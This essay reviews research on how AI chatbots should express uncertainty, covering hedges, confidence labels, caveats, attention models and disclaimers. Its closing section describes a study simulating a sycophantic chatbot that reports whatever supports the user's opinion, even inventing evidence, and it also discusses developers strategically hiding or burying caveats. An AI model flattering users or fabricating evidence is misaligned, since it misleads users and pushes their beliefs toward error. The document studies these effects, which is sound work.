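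Even official definitions differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales, on which "likely" means 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% for NATO. People also don't always use the definitions they are given. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that giving readers the IPCC's conversion table only slightly reduced the mismatch between the definitions and readers' interpretations, and that some readers put the phrases in the wrong order.

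AI models' hedges vary much more than these short official lists. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 hedged sentences from four models and asked five people to score the confidence of each from 0 to 100. They set a normal range for each level of confidence based on scores from the annotators who had followed the instructions most carefully. Only about a quarter of the 50,000 scores fell within these ranges. Some annotators were probably careless, but the result suggests that developers shouldn't rely on their own sense of how confident a sentence sounds.

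*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people chose to rely on an AI answer after reading its opening words. They did so 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's", but only about 4% after phrases that began with "I'm not sure". All the rates are multiples of four percentage points, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, the differences between near-synonyms are uncertain, but the gap between confident and doubtful phrases is too large to be due to chance.

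### Positive and negative phrases

Two phrases can also express the same probability but draw attention to opposite outcomes, a property psychologists call directionality. "There is a chance that this will help" makes people think of success, while "It is not certain that this will help" makes them think of failure. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun studied the effects of directionality on decisions, predictions and reasoning in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999). In later experiments, Teigen and Brun (2003) found that people rated positive phrases such as "probable" and "possible" as more optimistic than negative ones such as "not certain" and "doubtful", and that the choice of phrase affected people's predictions and decisions.

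Even if two users agree that an answer has a 40% chance of being right, they could make different choices if one reads "there is a chance," which sounds like encouragement to try, and the other reads "it is doubtful," which sounds like advice not to. Such phrases contain a hidden recommendation, which causes the same problem as telling every user to see a doctor.

Listeners can reasonably respond to a phrase's direction when the speaker chose it freely, because choosing "there is a chance" over "it is not certain" may show what the speaker expects or recommends. But if a developer has put the same phrase in a template for every doubtful answer, its direction provides no information about any particular answer. A user who reads it as they would a friend's remark mistakes the framing for such information.

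Repetition can strengthen the effect. In experiments where two advisers each called an event "rather unlikely", some people concluded that it was "quite unlikely". The phrase's direction matters more than the probability it expresses, so two advisers who both say "there is a chance" can make an event seem more likely. A chatbot that repeats a negative hedge within an answer might lower users' confidence more than it should, although the experiments used separate advisers.

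### First-person and impersonal hedges

Hedges also differ in whom they present as uncertain. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", with impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". In the 2023 experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI system. The other three saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, one with no hedges, one with first-person hedges and one with impersonal hedges.

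The AI system was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. In the two groups with hedges, the researchers added one to half of the answers, chosen at random. A hedge was therefore as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
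| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and improved accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording has stronger effects, but the two wordings differed significantly from each other only in people's willingness to use the system, not in agreement or accuracy.

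Comparing answers within each group shows a different pattern, in which the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on the answer it was attached to. With impersonal hedges, people agreed with 84.7% of the answers that had no hedge and 70.9% of those that had one, a significant difference. With first-person hedges, the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, and the difference was not significant.

One explanation is that people treated the impersonal hedge more like a signal and the first-person hedge more like framing. Compared with the group that saw no hedges, the impersonal group agreed less with hedged answers and slightly more with unhedged ones, much as the implied truth effect would predict. The first-person group agreed less overall and distinguished less between hedged and unhedged answers. Participants' written comments afterwards support this explanation, since 20.7% of the first-person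 group attributed the hedges to limitations of the AI system, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. This evidence is only suggestive, because Kim and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test this explanation.

It would also explain why hedges placed at random made people more accurate. The system was right only half the time, but people who saw no hedges agreed with 81% of its answers, so they stood to gain from trusting it less in general. First-person hedges may have helped by reducing this excess trust. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the same loss of trust could have made people less accurate. Even with the system that was right half the time, people who saw first-person hedges did no better than those who had no AI.

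Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance, cites this experiment in support of first-person hedges. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users. That advice is sound, because an impersonal hedge might work better for users who already trust a model too little.

### Labels, percentages and source icons

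Developers can also express doubt outside the text of an answer, with a label or a number below it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several such indicators on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and came with one of the following:

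- no indicator
- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons that stood for sources
- source icons with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree"

Participants rated the answer's accuracy on a five-point scale. Across the four formats that expressed confidence, the average rating was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The 0.15-point difference was statistically significant but small, and it did not vary significantly between formats. Taken at face value, the percentages meant that an 85% answer was nearly three times as likely to be right as a 30% one.

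The format itself had small effects. Before people learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot most when they saw a confidence label, slightly less when they saw source icons, and least when they saw a percentage. The bubble made a worse overall impression than the plain label, although both gave the same information.

A source indicator can also be framing, as the source icons show. Right and wrong answers had the same icons, and participants saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't open the sources. The icons could therefore make an answer look better supported without helping anyone check it. In real use, a working link can provide evidence, but only to people who read the source.

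Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust or overall impression. This doesn't show that indicators are useless, since a Bayesian would also ignore a forecast about an answer once the outcome was known. On average, trust fell more among people shown high confidence than among those shown low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly. But high confidence had also led to more favourable first impressions, so trust may have fallen more partly because it started higher.

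People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, regardless of the indicator. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the higher stakes. Every medical answer, but none of the others, ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional, which may also have lowered the ratings.

Interviews with eight AI users suggest one reason the percentages had so little effect. Most preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but the users disagreed about what the percentages measured. Some thought "85% confidence" was the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A number clears up whether "likely" means 60% or 90%,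 but users still have to know what it is a percentage of.

### The same hedge in another language

Languages differ in how often people hedge and what they mean by it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied this with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language pair. Participants saw hard geography questions with the beginning of an AI answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They did half the task in each language, so the researchers could compare the same people's responses in both.

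German and French hedges had roughly the same effect as English ones. People relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English after every kind of phrase, including expressions of doubt. The researchers point out that Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" and "maybe" more often in ordinary speech. They may therefore be right to discount such a hedge from another person, but wrong to discount it from an AI model that hedges only when it is uncertain.

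The models in the study, which date from 2024, also hedged more in Japanese. When prompted to express its confidence, GPT-4o used a weak phrase in 59% of its Japanese answers, while most of its English answers contained a moderate or strong one. Japanese users also gave each hedge less weight, which could offset any protection from the extra hedging. Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying how often people relied on strongly worded answers by how often such answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, the result was 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English. These figures are the risk per strongly worded answer, not the risk across all answers, and the reliance and error rates come from different sets of questions.

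A larger set of languages gives a more complicated picture. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Hindi and Chinese. Seven to ten native speakers of each language then gave the lowest and highest probability that each phrase might express. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language, so the researchers represent each phrase as a probability distribution instead of a single number.

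The ratings differed significantly between languages at every level of confidence. Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher probabilities to the least confident answers than speakers of the other languages, while Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to the most confident answers. Because each language had so few raters, some of these differences may be between individuals rather than languages. The model also wrote different sentences in each language, so the phrases may not have been equally strong.

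The lower Japanese ratings don't necessarily conflict with the greater reliance that Rathi and colleagues found, because one study measured what probability people thought a phrase expressed and the other measured whether people would rely on the answer. If a developer translated its English hedges by matching their probabilities, users could still make different decisions in different languages. The developer would have to test decisions in each language to find out.

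### Numbers, words or both

Numbers express doubt more precisely than words, but they can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. People and organisations usually prefer words, which seem more natural. Combining the two works better than using words alone, at least in climate reports. In a study by Budescu and colleagues, one group could consult the IPCC's conversion table, while the other saw the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary of the study, 27% of people interpreted the phrases as the IPCC intended, and adding the numbers raised this to 40%. People who saw the ranges also distinguished more clearly between phrases, and interpretations varied less across languages, which could be useful for a chatbot with users around the world.

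Even when they could see the number, most people didn't read the phrases as intended. One reason may be that the official ranges don't match ordinary usage. Budescu reports a reanalysis that set new ranges based on how Americans use the same four phrases, then tested them on responses from Australia and the United Kingdom. About 40% of the responses fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. He recommends ranges that match ordinary usage, don't overlap, and always appear next to the words. Authors could also give a narrower range when the evidence allows, such as "likely (65%–75%)".

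The ranges in caveats should also reflect the decisions users face. "Likely (66%–100%)" doesn't help a user who needs at least 75% confidence, because the probability could be above or below that. Splitting the range at 75% would solve this problem, but a user who needs 90% would want another split there.

A developer can't rely on the model to choose the right phrase. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models sets of simulated predictions and asked them to describe each set with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but they didn't reliably choose stronger phrases for higher probabilities. They did even worse when describing how uncertain a prediction was. The context, such as cancer or a restaurant recommendation, could also affect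 their choices. Giving them the relevant statistics reduced the effect of context, but they still didn't reliably match phrases to probabilities. Most of the models were small, though the set included GPT-5.4. A fixed table that converts each probability into a phrase would avoid these errors, provided the probability was sound.

Warren and colleagues compared verbal labels against percentages but didn't test the two together, so the case for combining them in chatbots rests mainly on the climate research. Interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest the number would also need an explanation. A caveat could read "Probably right: about 75 of every 100 answers with this label are correct". This gives the user a label, a number and an explanation, but a developer could use it honestly only after checking enough of those answers to know the figure was true.

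## Limited attention: when a well-meaning adviser should say less

A caveat with a label, a number and an explanation is clearer than "probably", but it takes longer to read, and one answer may need several. Blackwell's theorem, which guarantees that caveats never hurt a Bayesian user on average, assumes that reading takes no effort. If reading does take effort, users skip some of the information, and which parts they skip depends on what else the answer includes. A developer that only wants users to make good decisions may then help them more by leaving out some true information.

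### A reader who pays for what they learn

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, work out when a well-meaning sender should say less. The sender chooses what information to make available, and the receiver chooses how much of it to take in. Learning takes effort, which the receiver weighs against the benefit of a better decision. The sender cares only about how good the decision is, like a teacher who wants students to learn as much as possible however tired they get.

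They prove that full information is the best policy in every decision problem if and only if there is a single issue, meaning two possible states. With two states, a receiver can learn only which is more likely, so hiding information can only leave the receiver knowing less. With three or more, receivers also choose which states to tell apart, and the sender may want them to distinguish different ones.

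The model in the worked example has two levels of confidence, so the only issue is whether an answer is doubtful. Even if users found caveats tiresome, a benevolent developer should still mark every doubtful answer and leave confident ones unmarked. The developer has reason to say less only when an answer raises several issues at once.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, find the best policy for a version with simple payoffs. Let θ be the true state, a number, and a the receiver's action. Let μ be the prior and v the posterior, each a list with one probability per state. Then

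decision loss = (a − θ)²

attention cost = κ × ‖v − μ‖²

The double bars stand for the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, and κ is how much the receiver dislikes effort. The receiver's best choice of a is the average state under the posterior.

A policy works as intended only if the receiver pays full attention to it. To check this, the sender puts the messages in order of the actions they lead to and compares each with the next. If the two messages lead to actions a and a′ and beliefs v and v′, the receiver will bother to tell them apart only if

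|a′ − a| ≥ √κ × ‖v′ − v‖

The left side is how much the distinction changes the action, and the right side is how much effort making the distinction takes. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that if every neighbouring pair passes this test and no message is redundant, the receiver attends to everything.

### The teacher's problem

In their main example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam in which the correct answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can give any answer from −1 to 1 and loses marks according to the squared error. Suppose the three answers are equally common.

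If the teacher reveals everything, the beliefs "certainly true" and "certainly uncertain" are √2 apart, while the student's answers under them differ by 1. The student therefore learns all three categories only if κ is at most 0.5. If κ is higher, the student learns which way each question leans but not which ones are uncertain, and answers 2/3 or −2/3 to everything, with an average loss of 0.222.

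At a cost of 0.6, the teacher can prevent this by labelling about 7% of the true and false questions "uncertain". That label then leads to a less extreme belief, which is closer to the beliefs produced by the other two labels and so takes less effort to distinguish from them. The student pays attention to all three categories and makes mistakes only on the mislabelled questions, so the average loss falls to 0.045. Lipnowski and colleagues call this downplaying.

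As paying attention takes more effort, the teacher has to downplay more questions. Eventually it is better to exaggerate, presenting uncertain questions as true or false. The student then makes smaller but more frequent mistakes. The table gives the best policy at several levels of effort.

| Attention cost κ | Teacher's best policy | Loss if the teacher reveals everything | Loss under the best policy |
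|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Reveal everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Present 7% of true and false questions as uncertain | 0.222 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 | Present 21% of them as uncertain | 0.222 | 0.138 |
| 1.0 | Present every uncertain question as true | 0.222 | 0.167 |
| 1.8 | Present 79% of uncertain questions as true and 21% as false | 0.222 | 0.205 |
| Above 2 | Nothing helps, because the student ignores it all | 0.667 | 0.667 |

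With these priors, the switch from downplaying to exaggerating happens when the cost is about 0.86. That point depends on the priors, but full disclosure always stops being best at a cost of 0.5, and information always becomes useless above 2.

### An answer with several caveats

The reply to the dizzy user could caution that chest pain or fainting needs urgent care, that blood pressure drugs can also cause dizziness, that extra water may not help, and that the assistant is not a doctor. The test for neighbouring messages suggests weighing how much each caveat would change what the user does against how much it gives them to take in. The caveat about chest pain could send someone to hospital, while the one about water would change very little. Two caveats that call for the same action can share a sentence, since the user doesn't need to work out which one applies.

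Leaving out a minor caveat helps the others only if they compete for attention. A user might skim the list, conclude that the problem is probably harmless, and stop without reading the warning about chest pain. A shorter list could get the user to read that warning. But if the user would judge each caveat separately, deleting one would do nothing for the rest.

The result about downplaying doesn't justify softening serious warnings. In the exam, treating a true statement as uncertain is as bad as the reverse, but treating a heart condition as a minor complaint can do far more harm than an unnecessary appointment. Downplaying produces rare but large mistakes, so it is a poor choice when the largest ones could be fatal. Exaggeration suits medical caveats better. If users won't read three grades of warning, a developer could drop the middle one and give borderline cases the more serious warning.

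The sender also has to know how much effort its readers will make. Suppose the teacher designs the lesson for a student with an attention cost of 0.6. A more diligent student, with a cost of 0.4, loses 0.045 instead of nothing. A less diligent one, with a cost of 0.8, stops giving the lesson full attention and loses 0.280, more than the 0.222 they would lose if the teacher had revealed everything. A chatbot has readers of both kinds, so a selection of caveats that suits the average reader could leave many worse off than a complete list.

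### When the message itself takes effort

In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the receiver spends effort learning about the world, as an analyst does when working through a data set. Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, instead study a receiver who spends effort deciphering what the sender has written, which seems closer to reading a chatbot's answer.

They measure the receiver's effort by mutual information, which here means how much the receiver's perception reveals about the message. An earlier presentation of this work, *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019), splits that effort into learning about the state and keeping track of details in the message that are unrelated to it. Because irrelevant detail adds effort, a sender can make reading easier by writing more simply.

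Their receiver chooses between two actions, such as seeing a doctor or staying at home. Two recommendations are enough in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model but may not be here, because the receiver sometimes ignores a recommendation, and how often depends on how much seems to be at stake.

A sender who shares the receiver's goals does best to give the same message in medium-stakes and high-stakes cases, and full detail in low-stakes ones. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel describes this as giving a definitive recommendation when the right action is clear and leaving the receiver to study the details when it is not. Receivers read the recommendation carefully because it might concern a high-stakes case, so they also take more care in medium-stakes cases.

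For the dizzy user, this would mean one plain instruction, "see a doctor about this", for every case that clearly needs a doctor, and a fuller discussion for close calls. The single instruction works because the same action is right for everyone in the first group. If some of them should call an ambulance instead, the instruction would hide a distinction that matters.

Bloedel and Segal also identify two situations in which a benevolent sender should reveal everything. The first is when there are only two possible states, as in Lipnowski and colleagues' model. The second is when the receiver has a fixed amount of attention to give, whatever the message contains. That receiver already wants to use this attention to make the best decision, so the sender has nothing to correct. Hiding information helps only when it leads people to pay more attention in total. Experiments would need to test whether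 a shorter list of caveats does this for chatbot users or just gives them less to read.

Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, considers a third kind of effort, that of looking at all. Someone who searches a news feed for news and finds only advertisements has still spent the time. People therefore put in more effort when they expect the content to be more informative, so users who find a list of boilerplate caveats have little reason to open the next one.

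The effort of looking for caveats limits what a self-interested sender can do. The blame-averse developer in the worked example puts caveats on 64% of the confident answers, which leaves the user with 0.20 per answer, the same as without caveats. If looking for caveats takes effort equivalent to 0.05 per answer, the user will stop looking and act on everything. To keep the user looking, the developer can put caveats on at most 55% of the confident answers, which raises the value of the user's decisions to 0.25 per answer. The user makes better decisions, but the effort of looking cancels the gain. Dall'Ara proves a similar result for a sender facing receivers with different needs. Under certain conditions, the sender reveals more when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none.

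### Getting used to warnings

In all these models, people ignore a message only when reading it isn't worth the effort. Research on computer security suggests that they also stop reading out of habit. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures.

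According to *When information security depends on font size*, people can be habituated to a warning they have never seen if it looks like notifications they know. If a chatbot opens every caveat with "Please note that", users may learn to skip those sentences, even when one contains something important.

Brain imaging also shows a weaker response to repeated warnings. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* found a strong effect, but participants saw the repetitions within a short period, while computer users normally see such warnings days or weeks apart. People who consult a chatbot only occasionally may also see its caveats that far apart.

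Hospital staff see warnings far more often. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician described reading an alert the first time and afterwards remembering only that it was "not relevant to me", not which drugs it mentioned. Others clicked through alerts automatically.

If people tire of a warning over time, a developer could change its appearance, but if they get too many warnings at once, the developer has to remove some. Ancker and colleagues designed their study to separate these two problems, habituation and overload. They found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more per visit. Clinicians with more patients or appointments were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload alone didn't explain the pattern. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats for the same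 patient within a year, so repeats are an obvious place to start cutting. The evidence against habituation is less firm. Ancker and colleagues found no decline over time, but they cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested frequent warnings on chatbot users in a field study. The researchers built a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each answer from ChatGPT or Claude for problems such as overconfidence, flattery or invented facts. A small coloured label below the answer shows the number of issues. Users who click it see an explanation, with the relevant passages highlighted.

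Forty-five frequent users ran the extension for two weeks, with its labels hidden in the first week and visible in the second. In the second week, the extension flagged 44% of 3,503 answers, or about 34 flagged answers per person. Many flags repeated the same concern within a few turns, and counting each such run once lowers the rate to 31%. About 91% of the flags were for low-risk issues.

Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, and they found the tool clear and minimally disruptive. But the researchers found no clear change in behaviour, possibly because most of the flagged problems were too minor to act on. The flags were also imperfect. On a test set of 100 conversations, the checker's judgement of whether there was any issue matched the researchers' 75% of the time, compared with 71% for a second human. Participants could also earn up to $40 for rating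 the flags, so they probably read more of them than ordinary users would.

### Removing doubtful content instead of marking it

A developer can also shorten an answer by removing the doubtful claim, which leaves nothing to add a caveat to. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared the two approaches with 148 IBM employees. Participants played journalists who had to write about little-known people using AI-generated biographies, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. They saw one of five versions:

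- the original text
- the text with doubtful facts highlighted in orange
- the text with reliable facts highlighted in blue
- the text with doubtful facts removed and replaced by "[..]"
- the text with doubtful facts made vague, such as "another country in the 1950s" for "Paris in 1950"

After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could check it on Wikipedia through a link.

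| | Original | Doubtful facts highlighted | Reliable facts highlighted | Doubtful facts removed | Doubtful facts made vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgements | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Completeness, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.39 | 3.61 | 3.07 | 3.43 |

Participants judged statements significantly better when doubtful facts were left out or made vague than when they were highlighted, but neither version was judged significantly better than the original text. Both raised trust compared with each of the other three. Perceived completeness did not differ significantly, but participants knew little about the people described, so they may not have noticed what was missing.

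The higher trust was justified because Do and Geyer used human fact-checks to decide what to hide, and corrected the vague versions by hand. A real system would make mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of the false facts but also flags 20% of the true ones. A typical biography in the study had about 15 false facts and 19 true ones, so the edited version would keep 3 false facts and lose about 4 true ones. Readers couldn't recover the lost facts, and they might trust the remaining errors more than before. Highlighting would at least leave all the facts on the page. Do and Geyer exclude flawed systems and high-stakes decisions from their conclusions.

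Hiding a doubtful claim also differs from hiding a caveat, because participants in this study lost mostly false information, while Lipnowski and colleagues' student loses true information.

### Who decides what users don't need to know

The obvious objection to selective silence is that it is paternalistic. In the attention models, it is paternalistic in a precise sense, because the sender ignores the receiver's effort. At an attention cost of 0.6, downplaying reduces the student's average loss on the exam from 0.222 to 0.045, but the student has to work harder. When that effort is included, the total loss rises from about 0.36 to 0.40. More generally, in Lipnowski and colleagues' model, offering receivers less information never makes them better off by their own reckoning, because they can already ignore whatever they like.

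A defender of selection could reply that a few seconds of reading matter little compared with a missed heart condition, or that users underestimate how useful caveats are to them. Both replies are reasonable for serious risks, but weaker when a user has thought about how much effort the question deserves and wants a quick answer.

Selection can also hide self-interest, because a developer that omits a caveat to keep users focused produces the same text as one that omits it to keep them using the product. In *Attention Manipulation* (2017), sellers must tell the truth but can still effectively hide information that would put buyers off. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hebert and Zhong (2022) study a platform that wants as much of its users' attention as possible. Its best strategy is to send rare but highly informative messages, and how it measures engagement determines how far the information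 departs from what would be best for users.

Requiring developers to include every caveat would not solve this problem, because too much information can serve a self-interested sender just as well. Bloedel and Segal find that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's may supply extra detail about the very cases where they disagree, so that the receiver makes more mistakes. In *Strategic Obfuscation*, Linhares and Monte (2025) explain fine print with a model in which a firm chooses how hard its product information is to process. The firm may let consumers learn part of that information to keep sales up while inducing mistakes. A chatbot could similarly bury a warning about a sponsored product among nine trivial ones.

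Layered disclosure is a compromise in which the answer includes only the caveats most likely to change a decision and the rest are one click away, as in Elangovan and colleagues' extension. Do and Geyer suggest something similar for hidden facts, which readers could reveal by moving the mouse over the text. This helps diligent readers and those with more at stake, for whom one short list works badly. But if opening the second layer took no effort, users would face the full list again, with the problems that led the developer to shorten it. The click therefore has to discourage some people, and a self-interested developer could exploit that to hide caveats in the second layer.

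Giving caveats on request lets users decide what to focus on. Someone who asks "what could go wrong if I take this with ibuprofen?" will probably read the reply. But people can't ask about a risk they have never heard of, so this approach suits limits and details better than urgent warnings. With a line such as "four minor caveats left out", users would at least know there was something to ask for. The "[..]" in Do and Geyer's study had the same purpose, and most of the six people they consulted on the design preferred it to a longer notice.

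Neither arrangement settles which caveats belong in the answer itself, so the developer should also adopt and publish a rule for choosing them. Bloedel and Segal show why even a benevolent sender benefits from committing to a rule. Without commitment, a sender who sees that a case is fairly serious will describe it as very serious to make sure the receiver pays attention. Receivers learn to expect this, and the sender can then convey at most which of the two actions is better. A published rule also lets users learn from what an answer leaves out. A user who knows that the model mentions every dangerous drug interaction it finds can take some reassurance from an answer that mentions none. To check that a developer follows its rule, an auditor would need to see the caveats the model left out as well as those it included, and test whether the omissions tend to favour the developer.

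## General disclaimers about the AI: "I can make mistakes"

Many chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer. Because it appears under every answer, the line can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. It can still change what they believe if they are unsure how good the chatbot is. Economists call a hidden quality of the sender (here, the chatbot), such as its accuracy or honesty, the sender's type. A general disclaimer is evidence about the type, so it changes users' confidence in all the chatbot's answers.

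### A disclaimer as evidence about the source

Suppose reliable chatbots are right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 60%. A user thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a new chatbot is reliable, and so expects 80% of its answers to be right.

Now suppose 90% of unreliable chatbots carry a disclaimer but only 30% of reliable ones do, perhaps because weak products attract more complaints. The disclaimer is then evidence that the chatbot is unreliable. Its likelihood ratio of one third cuts the odds of reliability from 2:1 to 2:3. The chance that the chatbot is reliable falls to 0.40, and the chance that any given answer is right falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72. A user with a threshold of 0.75 would stop acting on its answers.

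If careful developers are more likely to admit that their AI can make mistakes, the rates could be reversed. A disclaimer would then raise the odds that the AI is reliable to 6 to 1, and the user's confidence in each answer from 0.80 to 0.86.

| Share of chatbots with the disclaimer | Probability right, with disclaimer | Probability right, without disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of reliable, 90% of unreliable | 0.72 | 0.88 |
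| 90% of reliable, 30% of unreliable | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| All of both | 0.80 | – |

The same disclaimer can therefore lower or raise trust, depending on who the user thinks would write it. A gain in trust would be hard to sustain, however. If a disclaimer made people trust a chatbot more, developers of unreliable chatbots would add it too, since it is easy to add, and users could no longer use it to tell reliable chatbots from unreliable ones. At most, new users would learn from it that chatbots in general can make mistakes.

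### How people respond to general disclaimers

*The Transparency Trap* argues that people read disclaimers as signs of honesty, and claims in its subtitle that disclaimers "create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions". The evidence for this is weak. In the study, 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings for short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Each passage had either no disclaimer or one that appeared in ordinary type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top.

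Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 3.12 to 3.40, and placement had no significant effect. The 3.12 average was for passages that had no disclaimer, so the ratings can't be a good measure of influence. The claim about honesty rests on written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. The study also didn't compare trust with accuracy, so it couldn't detect overconfidence.

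A much larger, preregistered experiment, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), found that detailed information about risks lowers trust. The 500 participants, all American adults, saw the same five chatbot conversations about health. Of these participants, 116 saw only the usual warning at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first went through a series of cards that described risks of language models, each with an example. Some got cards about health risks in particular, and some also got an explanation of how the models work.

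People who had seen the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the usual line. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did, and the effect of the explanations was not significant (p = 0.07). But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. They rated that confidence at 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, which was not a significant difference. Evidence about the sender's type would produce both results, because it lowers a user's opinion of every answer without indicating which ones to doubt.

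The cards made AI less attractive relative to ordinary web search for medical questions and help with impairments, but people still preferred AI for emotional companionship. In exploratory tests, the cards made people who knew more about AI more confident in their decisions and lowered trust most among people who knew less.

The experiment doesn't show whether the usual line has any effect, because every group without cards saw it. The cards also demanded more attention, since participants had to wait five seconds at each one, rate its importance and write a reflection afterwards. A short notice with the same content might have a much smaller effect. Participants never had to choose between right and wrong answers, so the lower trust may or may not have been an improvement.

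Another experiment suggests that what people do after a warning matters more than the warning itself. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 people a health chatbot that made false claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a small warning icon was not enough to reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. Some participants had to click it, while others could choose. Those who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, so the button may not fully explain their lower trust.

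Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 medical conversations and found no consistent link between disclaimers and wanting a second opinion. The conversations also differed in accuracy, tone and the wording of the disclaimer, so the study can't isolate the disclaimer's effect.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Users also infer how reliable a chatbot is from its answers. Suppose a user faces the same two kinds of chatbot and gives a claim a 0.20 chance of being true before the chatbot asserts it. Weighing all four combinations of a true or false claim and a reliable or unreliable chatbot, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the claim to 0.50 and lowers the probability that the chatbot is reliable from 0.67 to 0.54. If the user had started at 0.80, the claim's probability would rise to 0.94 and the chatbot's reliability to 0.73. A chatbot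 therefore gains credibility by agreeing with the user. This is reasonable if the chatbot reaches its answers independently, but a flattering chatbot can gain the same credibility without deserving it.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate what happens when such a conversation goes on for a long time. The user wants to know whether something is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts at 0.50. In the simulation it is always true. Each of 100 rounds has four steps:

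1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each one points to the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it flatters, which means that it reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
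4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

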